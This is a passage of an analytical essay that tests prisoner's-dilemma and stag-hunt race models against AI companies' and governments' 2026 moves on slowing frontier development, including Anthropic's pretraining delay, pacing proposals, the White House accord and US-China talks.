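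Anthropic's next delay is a better test, because Amodei said no incident had caused it. On November 30 he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other staff to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

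Tech Trenches is sceptical because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The company had also disclosed the delay in October, in the documents for its stock market listing, where it warned investors that safety work might slow it relative to competitors. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes there was some delay. But Anthropic released two new models ten days before the listing, so the delay did not affect what it could sell that quarter.

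The reported delay is evidence that a company will give up a few weeks when a rival is a few months away, but much weaker evidence that it would make larger sacrifices. A six-week delay hurts a company so little in Gan's contest that a modest benefit to safety, reputation or recruitment could outweigh the harm.

### Offers to slow down together

A company or government that publicly supports a joint slowdown could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because racers in both games prefer slowing down together to all racing. A racer that expects the others to hold back will do the same in a stag hunt but keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma.

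In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing it, but not for an immediate slowdown. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, so people who help to run the race describe pressures like those in the models. However, the signatories are self-selected, and their employers' payoffs may differ from theirs.

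In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, his reasons were AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed that companies first give independent evaluators permanent access, that companies in democracies then agree on common standards and limits, and that governments finally seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access.

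By Berkowitz's count, the four biggest companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk was more guarded. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

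Altman's promise is what a stag hunt would predict, and it could shorten the time before rivals learn that someone has sped up. Musk's version could lengthen that time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lag between developing a system and deploying it gives a company that cheats more time to build a hidden lead. Pacing could therefore become harder to sustain if companies delay releases without slowing research.

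Anthropic seems willing to accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too. Tech Trenches reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. A company might take this position because it values caution but fears being overtaken, or because it expects the rule to hurt its competitors more.

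Critics attribute the calls for a slowdown to self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for one. A rule that keeps every company in its current position can benefit the leader. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks calls the later proposals "regulatory capture" because big companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. A slowdown could also save companies money. UA.News cites the journalist Reed Albergotti's argument that each new model costs more, so investors would more easily see a route to profit if companies stopped spending billions on an endless race.

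The models assume self-interest of this kind, so it doesn't refute them. But it does make it harder to infer a fear of disaster from a call for restraint. Karpf's point also explains Anthropic's position better than OpenAI's, since he describes OpenAI as losing to Anthropic. OpenAI might still risk little by supporting restraint if nobody expects a rule to follow.

Slowing down together is also legally risky, because a pact between competitors might count as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked lawmakers whether such a pact would be lawful. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei acknowledged some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The absence of a formal agreement is therefore poor evidence that companies would break one.

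By the end of November the companies had begun asking for rules. Amodei wanted Congress to let the government block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may surpass humans and raising the limits as companies proved their safeguards. OpenAI wanted to track a model's intelligence partly by how accurately it predicts the next piece of text. The company's chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate this measure differently, so it would be hard to use to check whether rivals had kept an agreement.

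Model releases continued in the meantime. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly account of Amodei's second essay, counts four new Gemini models from Google between mid-October and November 18. Releases are an imperfect measure of speed, since a company may be selling work it finished months earlier, but these are no evidence that the September endorsements slowed anyone.

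Competition sometimes spreads precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that this happens partly because recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. Most race models don't include competition for staff, so they leave out this reward for taking precautions. thezvi objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, and that this encourages its rivals to race as well.

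### A race with measurable quality

Race models share a more basic prediction, that competition to be first makes people finish sooner and do worse work. Outsiders can't test this directly on AI companies because they have no common measure of how much care went into a model. Quality can be measured in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with standard statistics on each structure's precision and fit to the experimental data.

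Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records in *Race to the Bottom* (2025). They first estimated how important each structure would have looked before anyone solved it. The more promising structures attracted more competition, took less time to complete and were of lower quality. That pattern alone could mean that important proteins are harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked separately at structures from scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The pattern was weaker for those structures, which suggests that the race caused much of the difference in quality.

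The study of protein structures is better evidence for corner-cutting than anything the AI companies did in 2026, because it covers many separate contests and includes a comparison group. It applies most directly to companies rushing to release a product. Scientists racing to publish a protein structure don't face a shared disaster if the work is poor, so the study can't show whether fear of one would make competitors careful again. It also doesn't test the effect of enmity between states.

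### What governments did

The models predict that a government that sees the race as strategic will refuse rules that would slow its own companies, but may accept measures that would not. Two such governments may hold talks, but they are unlikely to agree on a joint limit unless each trusts the other or can inspect its work.

American policy fits this description. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it includes no penalties and no limit on speed. The same day, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Two months later, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's column.

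Fear of losing to China is only one explanation. Trump may think the danger is small, in which case he would refuse to slow down even if he did not mind coming second. Sacks's objection concerns the cost to small companies, not China. Two months is very little time for Congress to pass a law. The record so far fits a model with high enmity, a model with low believed risk, and the ordinary slowness of a legislature.

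The United States and China agreed to a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, which the American government announced after a summit in September. Neither requires a country to slow down, so even governments in a prisoner's dilemma could agree to them. The incident channel could still help ease the race later. An accident is more likely to do so if it raises both governments' estimates of the risk, and governments that share information about accidents are more likely to revise their estimates together.

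Amodei calls for pacing AI development but argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also supports limits on exports of advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft. In Gan's country model, there is more time for a pause when the follower takes longer to catch up. A Chinese official could reasonably see the same measures as an attempt to win the race, an example of the security dilemma that Jervis described.

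### Predictions that the record cannot test

The models' main output is a probability of disaster, which cannot be checked against the events of 2026. A year without a catastrophe is consistent with a risk of 1% or 50%. The incidents show that AI agents can cause harm their developers did not intend, but they do not show whether a race with two companies would have been safer than one with four.

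Predictions about the number of racers are just as hard to test. New companies tend to enter when a technology improves, so a rise in accidents after they arrive could come from the technology instead of the competition. A merger or departure that happened for reasons unrelated to safety would be better evidence, especially if outsiders had measured the remaining companies' precautions before and after.

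Better records could settle some of the questions about companies. If companies gave embedded evaluators their training schedules in advance, the evaluators could later confirm whether a delay happened and whether rivals sped up in response. Comparing several delays, some after incidents and some not, would help show whether companies delay because they fear a shared disaster or because they want to avoid lawsuits.

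There may never be enough cases to test the models' predictions about states. The race to the most advanced AI is mainly between two governments, and their public statements are partly bargaining. Two governments will race if both prefer racing, but also if both would rather pause and don't trust each other. Telling these situations apart would require observing how a government acts when it has good reason to believe its rival will stop. The public record contains no offer to stop that was backed by inspections either side could rely on.
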